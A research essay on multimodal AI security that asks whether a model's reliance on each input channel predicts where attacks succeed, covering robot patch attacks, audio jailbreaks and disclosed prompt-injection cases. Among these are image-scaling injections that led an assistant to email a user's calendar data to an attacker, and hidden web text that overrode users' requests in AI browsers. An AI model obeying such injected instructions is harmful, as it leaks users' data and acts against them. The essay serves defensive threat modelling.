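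Another experiment on CMU-MOSEI comes closer to testing redundancy. Zhang and colleagues applied the penalty only to whichever channel was most vulnerable at that stage of training, then attacked the features. Accuracy under attack was 1.8 to 5.9 points higher when they penalised every channel, depending on the base method. They also tried training only against attacks on video, the most vulnerable channel in the undefended model. This was 1.0 to 3.9 points worse than ordinary adversarial training on all channels for three base methods, and 3.3 points better for the fourth.

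Protecting the other channels usually helped a little. However, the experiment singled out the most vulnerable channel, which may not be the dominant one. When the researchers attacked raw inputs instead of features, VARMAT's models kept 10% to 54% accuracy, depending on the base method.

### Retraining one encoder of CLIP

*Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models* retrains one CLIP encoder at a time on attacked examples from Hateful Memes, keeping the other frozen, and then attacks both channels. The table gives the resulting F1 scores. The original model scored 75.00 without an attack.

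| Encoder retrained | One-step attack on both channels | Multi-step attack on both channels |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.60 | 61.12 |
| Vision | 62.12 | 71.76 |
| Language | 64.13 | 70.80 |
| Both | 69.89 | 71.39 |

The one-step results contradict the redundancy claim, whichever channel dominates. Retraining only the vision encoder gave an F1 of 70.10 when the attacker altered just the images, but 62.12 when the attacker also altered the text, slightly worse than with no retraining. Retraining the language encoder as well added almost 8 points.

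The multi-step results suggest the opposite, since retraining either encoder alone worked about as well as retraining both. This is odd, because a multi-step attack should normally do at least as much damage as a one-step attack. Perhaps the researchers reused multi-step examples made for the original encoders, which would no longer be the worst case for the retrained ones. The abstract says that only retraining both encoders achieves complete recovery, but no version returned to 75.00, and retraining the vision encoder alone scored best under the multi-step attack.

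### Robot defences on one channel

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a camera defence also helps a robot policy with other kinds of disturbance. The defence, BYOVLA, finds regions of the image that the policy is too sensitive to and paints over them. On π0, it improved performance by an average of 4.0% under visual corruptions and by 0.0% under disturbances to other parts of the system, including the instruction. We would expect this from a defence that edits only images, and most of the disturbances were noise rather than optimised attacks. Still, the result does not support the idea that protecting the camera makes the instruction safer.

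Guo and colleagues' method trains the policy to produce the same movement when a disturbance leaves the task unchanged, and to tolerate errors in its movements. Training favours the disturbances that have caused the most measured harm so far and those that have rarely been tried. Across 17 kinds of disturbance, success rose by 12.6 points on π0 and 10.4 on OpenVLA.

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, also protect both channels. They train on corrupted instructions first, then on corrupted images, and finally on clean data to restore precision. They report gains of up to 12.6% on OpenVLA for kinds of corruption used in training and up to 7.8% for new ones. These headline figures don't separate the text stage's contribution from the image stage's.

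Puthumanaillam and colleagues defended only the instruction, by cleaning up the text before it reached π0.5 on LIBERO's Goal suite. They then measured how often their redirection attack still worked.

| Clean-up | Attack success (%) | Ordinary success retained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 100.0 |
| Standardising character codes | 92.4 | 99.7 |
| Standardising spaces | 83.7 | 99.4 |
| Removing punctuation | 58.3 | 98.6 |
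| Correcting spelling | 31.8 | 96.9 |
| Replacing with the nearest known task | 7.4 | 94.2 |

The last method works best because the policy only receives commands from a short approved list, but the robot can no longer accept requests outside that list. The method also can't stop someone who controls the whole instruction, since that person can ask for another task on the list. Spelling correction may be weaker than it looks if the search for edits did not include the corrector, because an attacker could include it and keep only the edits that survive correction.

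The experiment doesn't show what a camera attack would do to the same robot. A patch would bypass the text filter.

Xu and colleagues did the reverse and hardened OpenVLA's visual encoder. They trained it to produce nearly the same vectors for a patched image as the original encoder produces for the clean version, while leaving its vectors for clean images almost unchanged. They kept changing the patch during training and regularly restarted it so that the encoder would not adapt to a single design. The table shows failure rates in percent. The largest-error and wrong-direction patches are those Wang and colleagues designed for OpenVLA.

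| Patch | Before, average | After, Spatial | After, Object | After, Goal | After, Long | After, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 17.9 | 17.3 | 22.8 | 49.0 | 26.8 |
| Random noise | 46.7 | 19.4 | 16.0 | 23.0 | 50.2 | 27.2 |
| Xu and colleagues' patch | 100.0 | 39.4 | 58.6 | 73.9 | 91.2 | 65.8 |
| Wrong direction | 97.4 | 46.6 | 43.9 | 68.3 | 86.7 | 61.4 |
| Largest error | 97.4 | 65.4 | 58.8 | 91.6 | 97.4 | 78.3 |

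The hardened encoder removed nearly all the harm from random noise and helped against optimised patches, including two kinds it had not been trained on. But the robot still failed most of its tasks under every optimised patch, and patches designed to attack the hardened encoder might do more damage.

Xu and colleagues did not test attacks on the instruction. Their defence leaves the language backbone unchanged, so there is little reason to expect it to help against altered text. In VLA-Fool, random strings made an undefended OpenVLA fail 82.3% of the time, a higher rate than any of these patches caused against the hardened encoder. If the strings work equally well on the hardened model, the instruction is now its weaker channel. The comparison is rough because VLA-Fool used few trials and a different step limit.

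### Harm that outlasts the patch

A defender could also try to detect a patch and remove it from the images. Wu, Guo and colleagues measured how well this works after the patch has affected the robot (*Beyond Patch Removal*, September 2026). They used Xu and colleagues' patch on both cameras of OpenVLA-OFT. After the patch first measurably changed the robot's movements, they waited five more blocks of eight movements (two seconds), then removed the patch and let the same policy continue.

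To find out what made recovery hard, they repeated the runs with other disturbances in place of the patch. One was a patch with random content. Two others added errors to the robot's movements that were the same size as those the real patch caused. The direction of these errors changed at random in one case and stayed fixed in the other. The table gives the percentage of tasks the robot went on to complete.

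| Disturbance before removal | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random patch | 95.7 | 93.3 |
| Errors in changing directions | 89.9 | 93.3 |
| Errors in a fixed direction | 87.0 | 85.4 |
| Optimised patch | 36.2 | 39.3 |

The robot usually failed even after the optimised patch was removed, although its images were clean again and its instruction had been correct throughout. The matched disturbances did much less harm, so neither the blocked view nor the size of the errors explains these failures. Every failed run ran out of steps, and no object left the workspace, so a longer time limit might have allowed some recoveries.

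Wu and colleagues also trained a recovery adapter, a small set of extra weights that helps the policy move correctly while the patch is still visible. On the Long tasks, success rose from 7.7% to 47.4% when the adapter took over after one block of movements, but only to 20.5% when it took over after five. On the Goal tasks, success rose from 21.4% to 88.1% after one block and to 39.3% after five. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning did about equally well, so how soon the response began mattered more than which of these methods was used. The tests covered only 26 episodes on Long and 28 on Goal, all chosen because the original policy could recover once the patch was gone, and they did not include attacks on the instruction.

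### Giving the instruction more weight

Some developers may prefer to reduce dominance instead of filtering a channel. Fang and colleagues do this with counterfactual action guidance, which compares the movement a policy chooses with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, to the movement chosen from the images alone, $a_{\text{uncond}}$. The robot then carries out

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,\big(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}}\big)$$

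Setting $\omega = 1$ gives the ordinary policy, and a larger $\omega$ amplifies the difference the instruction makes. Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more on the scene. They obtained $a_{\text{uncond}}$ either by giving the same policy a blank instruction or by training a second policy without instructions.

The version with a second policy worked better. On LIBERO-CF, it raised π0.5's success at newly requested tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut the share of trials in which the robot did the scene's original task from 60.9% to 36.2%. For OpenVLA-OFT, success at the new tasks rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%. On a real robot arm, π0.5's success rose by an average of 17.2 points. Very large values of $\omega$ made movements less accurate.

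These experiments measure whether the robot follows new instructions, not whether it resists attacks. Still, the formula allows some predictions about attacks. If an attacker edits the instruction and shifts $a_{\text{cond}}$ by 1 cm at some step, the image-only movement stays the same, so the robot's movement shifts by $\omega$ cm, or 3 cm for OpenVLA-OFT. The setting that makes the robot follow instructions more closely would also make it more sensitive to altered text.

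A patch can change both terms. If it shifts $a_{\text{uncond}}$ by $u$ and $a_{\text{cond}}$ by $c$, the robot's movement shifts by

$$\omega c - (\omega - 1)\,u$$

When the two shifts are equal, the result is $c$, the same as without guidance. If the patch affects only $a_{\text{cond}}$, guidance makes the shift $\omega$ times as large. So reducing the camera's dominance in this way might not reduce the harm from a patch. The calculation covers a single step from the same position, and only attacks on a guided robot could show how the differences build up over a whole task.

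### Whether safety training carries over

Defending one channel against jailbreaks could protect the others if a model that learns to refuse typed requests also refuses them as images or speech. The evidence for images is mixed. The models that Li and colleagues tested relied partly on the same neurons to refuse harmful scenes as to refuse typed requests, but they refused the scenes much less often.

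VoxSafeBench found that leading models refused typed and spoken requests about equally often. Safety training in text may have carried over to speech, or developers may have also trained the models on harmful speech. To tell which, a researcher would have to give a model safety training in text alone and measure how often it refused spoken requests before and after.

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues also tested two defences against their audio jailbreaks on the same ten open models. One, VoiceShield, is a classifier that screens each recording before it reaches the model. The other is a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) that tells the model to be careful. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded and, in the last row, the percentage of harmless requests that the system refused.

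| Test | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Jailbreak wording read aloud | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Fictional setting | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Request hidden among harmless material | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| Best of 20 voices, accents or languages | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Best of 20 recordings with altered sound | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
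| Average of the six rows above | 24.5 | 16.5 | 6.4 |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

The defensive prompt, a general instruction, changed how the models responded to harmful speech, but it also led them to refuse nearly half of all harmless requests. Feng and colleagues describe VoiceShield as more precise, but by their own figures it added 1.7 points of wrong refusals for each point by which it lowered average attack success, about the same as the prompt's 1.6. In ordinary use, where most requests are harmless, either defence could turn away far more legitimate users than attackers.

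Feng and colleagues did not test typed requests, so their results don't show whether an attacker could get around these defences by switching to text. They do show a similar problem within the audio channel, where VoiceShield stopped nearly all the jailbreak wording but almost none of the attacks that tried 20 voices, accents or languages. Audio models generally rely more on a speaker's words than on the voice, so a guard that mainly catches harmful wording can leave a less influential part of the recording open to attack. The comparison is imperfect because some of the 20 versions were translations, which change the words as well as the sound.

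## Using reliance measurements in threat modelling

Because a defence on one channel often leaves another open to attack, defenders have to choose where to start. Security engineers usually choose through threat modelling, in which they list what a system has to protect (its assets), where outside data gets in (its entry points), what a given attacker can do, and what that attacker wants. This list doesn't include reliance, so a defender who has measured it still has to work out where it belongs.

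### Goals and access in the official frameworks

Vassilev and colleagues supply standard terms for attackers' goals and abilities. For generative systems, the goals are to disrupt the service, make it produce wrong or attacker-chosen output, extract private information, and enable misuse. An attacker may be able to send queries, alter outside material such as web pages, control some of the training data, or control the model itself.

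The taxonomy classifies attacks on predictive systems independently of the modality of the data. By design, it does not specify how an organisation should weigh these risks when deciding whether to use a system. It can therefore describe an attack through a camera or a microphone, but it does not help a defender choose which to protect.

MITRE's *ATLAS* is a public database of attack techniques against AI systems. Its July 2026 version has 16 tactics, which are attacker goals such as gathering information or stealing data. One tactic, AI Model Access, covers everything from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical place where a system collects its data. By this definition, a visitor who can leave a printed sheet in front of a robot's camera has a form of access to the model, even without an account.

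The list of known attack techniques is growing quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that one project with industry added more than 45 techniques and 20 case studies to the ATLAS database, which now has monthly releases. A new filter separates emerging techniques from mature ones, which helps defenders decide what to look at first.

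A reliance score is most useful after the defender has listed the entry points and who can write to each. It can then help estimate how much an attacker might achieve through an open channel. If the defender used the score to decide which channels to list, they would leave some out without checking who could reach them.

### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

Disclosed attacks on real products provide a rough test of whether reliance measurements would have identified the channel that was attacked. Most of these attacks are prompt injections, in which an attacker puts instructions into material that a model processes, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or developer. The injection is indirect if the attacker only writes to something that the system will take in later. MITRE's database entry for this technique, *Indirect*, covers both text and multimedia.

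*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an indirect injection through images. Many products shrink large pictures before passing them to a model. The researchers made pictures that look harmless at full size but show written instructions once shrunk. In the main demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which had access to the user's calendar. The assistant then emailed calendar data to the attacker. Similar attacks worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and other products.

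Trail of Bits did not measure reliance, so we can only guess what a measurement would have shown. People give a command-line assistant most of their instructions as typed text, and many sessions include no picture. A removal test averaged over ordinary sessions would probably rank text first and so miss the entry point. A test restricted to questions about pictures might rank images first. Even then, a researcher who supplied pictures already at the model's input size would not find the flaw, because it lies in the software that shrinks larger pictures.

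The attacker's access explains the case better. An outsider could not type into the victim's terminal, but could send a picture and hope that the victim would upload it. The theft also depended on the user seeing no preview of the shrunken picture and on the assistant acting without confirmation. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users exactly what the model receives. Its strongest recommendation is to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action, a protection that does not depend on which channel dominates.

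The same problem may affect audio. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), Black Hat Europe's summary of a talk on this research, lists audio transformations among the processing steps that attackers could exploit. A list of entry points should therefore include the steps between the sensor and the model, which a list of modalities would leave out.

### Web pages and road signs

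*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* describes flaws in two AI browsers that Chaikin and Sahib disclosed in October 2025. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. Perplexity's Comet let users screenshot a web page and ask the assistant about it. An attacker could put text on the page that was too faint for a person to notice, but the assistant extracted it from the screenshot and treated it as a command.

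Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet converted the screenshot to text before passing it to the language model, but could not confirm this because the software is closed-source. If they are right, the attack entered as an image and reached the language model as text. A reliance test on the language model alone might have shown that text was the dominant channel, but a filter on the user's typed question would still have missed the attack.

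The other browser, Fellou, sent a page's visible text to its language model whenever a user asked it to open the page, and that text could override the user's request. Ranking modalities could not have separated the request from the attacker's instructions, because both were text. Only the user could type the request, but anyone could publish a page. Chaikin and Sahib trace both flaws to a failure to keep trusted user input apart from untrusted web content. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* adds that the model cannot identify the source of its input.

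A browser assistant can have many such entry points. Anthropic lists web pages, embedded documents, advertisements and scripts. An advertisement would normally have almost no effect on the assistant's answers, so the assistant's average reliance on it would be close to zero, yet anyone who buys the space can put content there.

Attacks on road signs fit a dominance ranking better. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images that made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, and others that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes. The camera would rank first as the entry point, but if it is the system's only input, there are no others to compare it with. Ranking inputs by attacker access would also put the camera first, because anyone on the street can put a sticker on a sign. For a robot that also takes spoken orders, the camera may matter most in combination with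 speech, as it did when Chen and Ghadiyaram both spoke and displayed the same false instruction.

In the Fellou case, an analyst can identify the entry point from access but not from a ranking of modalities. In the Gemini CLI and Comet cases, the ranking depends on which task researchers test and where in the system they measure. These cases can't show how often a ranking would fail, because there are only a few of them and security researchers chose which products to examine.

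### Injection rates in system cards

System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, sometimes report attack success rates by route or use. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks sent directly through the chat. Attacks hidden in material such as emails, web pages and files succeeded 3.77% of the time, or about 75 times as often. Both kinds of attack can consist entirely of text, so modality is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The attacker's route probably matters, but the tests may also have differed in the attacks used and what counted as a failure.

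VentureBeat reports an even larger difference between two uses of Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

Models usually operate graphical interfaces through screenshots, but the two uses also differ in their tasks, their tools and how much outside material the model takes in, so these figures don't show that images are the weaker channel. The figures suggest that some situations are much safer than others. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost never all fail, yet all 200 failed 21.4% of the time.

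Developers publish few figures of this kind, and they don't sort them by modality. VentureBeat compared several developers' documents in 2026 and found that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 included injection tests for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 included them only for connectors, and Google published none for Gemini 3.

Attack success rates also vary widely between models. Gray Swan, a security firm, ran a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack counted as successful only if the model carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

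In a separate test by the same firm, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% on Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. An entry point can therefore become much safer from one version to the next, and a reliance score from the older model would not show that change.

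### Reliance as a screening test

A defender who uses reliance to choose which channels to protect is treating it as a screening test. The test gives a false alarm when it flags a channel that attackers can't exploit, and a miss when it fails to flag one they can exploit.

In an invented example, a company's systems have 100 channels, 20 of which are open to a realistic attack. A reliance test flags 40 channels, including 16 of the 20. The other 24 flags are false alarms, which waste effort but leave nothing exposed. Of the 60 channels that pass the test, 4 are open, or 6.7%. An attacker needs only one open channel, and if the risks are independent, a system with three passed channels has a 19% chance of having at least one. The test can therefore be useful for deciding where to start but still be too weak to justify dropping other defences.

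The experiments so far don't provide the real figures, but they show that a reliance test can produce both false alarms and misses. Yang and colleagues' most robust model relied more on vision but was easier to attack through audio, so a reliance test would have wrongly flagged vision as the weaker point and missed audio. The robot policy SmolVLA mostly followed the scene in one test, but irrelevant words in its instructions made it fail far more often.

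Reliance scores from one task can also be wrong for another. OpenVLA-OFT hardly uses its instruction in LIBERO's Object scenes but depends on it in the Goal scene. A warehouse that tested its robot in only one kind of scene could rank the robot's input channels incorrectly for the other kind.

The vulnerability estimate behind VARMAT may be a better predictor, because it concerns worst-case changes instead of average ones. Zhang and colleagues tested it by building an attack that divides a fixed allowance of change among the channels, giving larger shares to those with higher estimates. On CMU-MOSEI, they compared it with one that treated all channels alike, using four models with adversarial training but without VARMAT's penalty. At the strongest setting, the share of clips that the models classified correctly both before and after the attack was 0.6 to 8.1 percentage points lower under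 the unequal division.

The estimate therefore gave some indication of where to attack. However, the attack altered only encoded features, and Zhang and colleagues did not test splitting the allowance according to reliance. That test would be an easy way to compare the two predictors.

### A study that could measure the link

The existing comparisons cover too few models to show how well reliance predicts attack success. Yang and colleagues measured both, but mostly on versions of one classifier, and the comparison for typographic attacks included only five models.

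A better study would measure reliance on every channel in many models from different families before anyone attacked them. A separate team would then attack each channel with equal time and computing power, record success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and separate the results by attack goal and level of access. The team would also match the allowed changes across channels in at least two ways, such as by what a bystander would notice and by the resources an attacker would need.

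For each goal and level of access, the researchers could then fit

$$\log\frac{p_{im}}{1-p_{im}} = \alpha_i + \kappa_m + \beta R_{im} + \gamma V_{im} + \delta C_{im}$$

where $p_{im}$ is the chance that an attack on channel $m$ of model $i$ succeeds. The term $\alpha_i$ allows for some models being weaker overall, and $\kappa_m$ for some types of channel being easier to attack in general. $R$ is reliance, $V$ a vulnerability estimate and $C$ safeguard coverage. If $\beta$ is clearly positive, reliance adds information that the other terms do not supply.

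The term $\kappa_m$ matters because attackers can make very fine changes to pixels. If images also happened to dominate in most of the models tested, reliance would look like a good predictor even if it had nothing to do with the attacks' success. To separate the effect of reliance from that of fine control over pixels, researchers need models that differ in whether the same channel dominates. They could train these in pairs, for example one robot policy on scenes where the layout identifies the task and an otherwise identical policy on scenes where only the instruction does.

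The final test would be to predict the most attackable channel in model families that the researchers had not used to fit the equation. With three channels, random guessing would be right a third of the time. If predictions based on reliance were right half the time, a study would need about 65 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if many came from the same families, because related models tend to share weaknesses. The predictions should also have to beat simple rules such as "always choose the image", since a defender could apply those without measuring anything.

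### A procedure for one system

Until such a study exists, a defender can use reliance as one of several measurements:

1. **Name the goals.** Write down what an attacker might want and how much harm each result would do.
2. **List the entry points and who can write to them.** Separate text typed by the user from text that strangers supply, and include processing steps such as shrinking images.
3. **Measure average reliance.** Replace the content of each channel on tasks that the system really performs, and vary the order of the inputs where possible.
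4. **Estimate worst-case sensitivity.** Run the best available attack on each channel for each goal, and record the access and the number of attempts it needed.
5. **Measure safeguard coverage.** Send the same forbidden requests through each channel, and count how many the system understands and how many of those it refuses.
6. **Rank the channels for each attacker and goal.** Leave out channels that the attacker can't write to, then compare success rates and harm.
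7. **Protect and retest.** Let the attacker know about the new defences, switch channels and combine them.

Average reliance helps testers decide where to look first when time is short and shows which sensor faults would do the most damage without an attacker, but it plays no part in the ranking. Very low reliance is also a reason to ask whether the system needs the channel, because removing it closes that entry point. If testers run out of time before attacking a channel, they should record its worst-case sensitivity as unknown, even if its reliance is low.

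The defender should repeat the measurements after a change of model, task or software settings, and whenever a better attack appears.

### A warehouse robot

A hypothetical warehouse robot takes parcels from shelves and loads them onto pallets. It has a camera, and a microphone so that workers can tell it to stop or move. It also receives typed orders from the warehouse's computer, each of which includes a delivery note written by the customer.

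The company considers two attackers. A delivery driver can put a printed label in front of the camera or play a recording near the microphone, but cannot change an order. A customer can write a delivery note but never enters the building. An attacker might want the robot to damage a parcel, load one onto the wrong pallet, or drive into an aisle that is closed because people are working there. The robot should refuse to enter a closed aisle. Getting it to do so is the most serious goal, because a filter cannot undo a physical action, as Li and colleagues point out in their survey of robot safety.

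All the figures in this table are invented. The last three rows give the success rate of the best attack that the testers found.

| Measurement | Camera | Typed orders | Microphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reliance (%) | 70 | 25 | 2 |
| Can the driver write to it? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can the customer write to it? | No | Yes, through delivery notes | No |
| Forbidden requests understood (%) | 50 | 100 | 90 |
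| Understood requests refused (%) | 60 | 95 | 40 |
| Attack success: damaged parcel (%) | 60 | 10 | 5 |
| Attack success: wrong pallet (%) | 15 | 45 | 8 |
| Attack success: closed aisle (%) | 20 | 5 | 54 |

The robot's reliance on its microphone is only 2% because most of the test recordings contain only machine noise, and replacing one machine noise with another rarely changes what the robot does. But the robot understands 90% of forbidden spoken requests and refuses 40% of those, so $0.9 \times 0.6 = 54\%$ succeed.

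A ranking by reliance puts the camera first, typed orders second and the microphone last. The camera is the driver's best way to damage a parcel, so the ranking is right about that attack. But the driver's best way to send the robot into the closed aisle is the microphone, and the customer can attack only through the delivery note, which can send a parcel to the wrong pallet 45% of the time. If the company considers injuries worst, then misdirected parcels, then damaged ones, it should deal with the microphone first, the delivery notes second and the camera third, which is the reverse of the ranking by reliance.

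Suppose the company trusted the reliance ranking and hardened only the camera, cutting all three success rates for camera attacks to a quarter of their previous values. The driver could damage a parcel in only 15% of attempts, but could still use the microphone to send the robot into the closed aisle 54% of the time. The customer's success rate would not change.

Two cheaper changes would reduce the worst risks more. The company could let spoken commands stop the robot but never start a movement, and it could keep delivery notes out of the model's input text. Spoken requests could then no longer send the robot into the closed aisle, and customers could no longer write to the robot. Anyone within earshot could still stop it, but the company might accept that so workers can stop it in an emergency.

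The camera would then be the most urgent channel, as the reliance ranking had suggested. The driver could still use a label to send the robot into the closed aisle in 20% of attempts, so the company would also need a safeguard that does not depend on the model, such as a physical barrier across the aisle.
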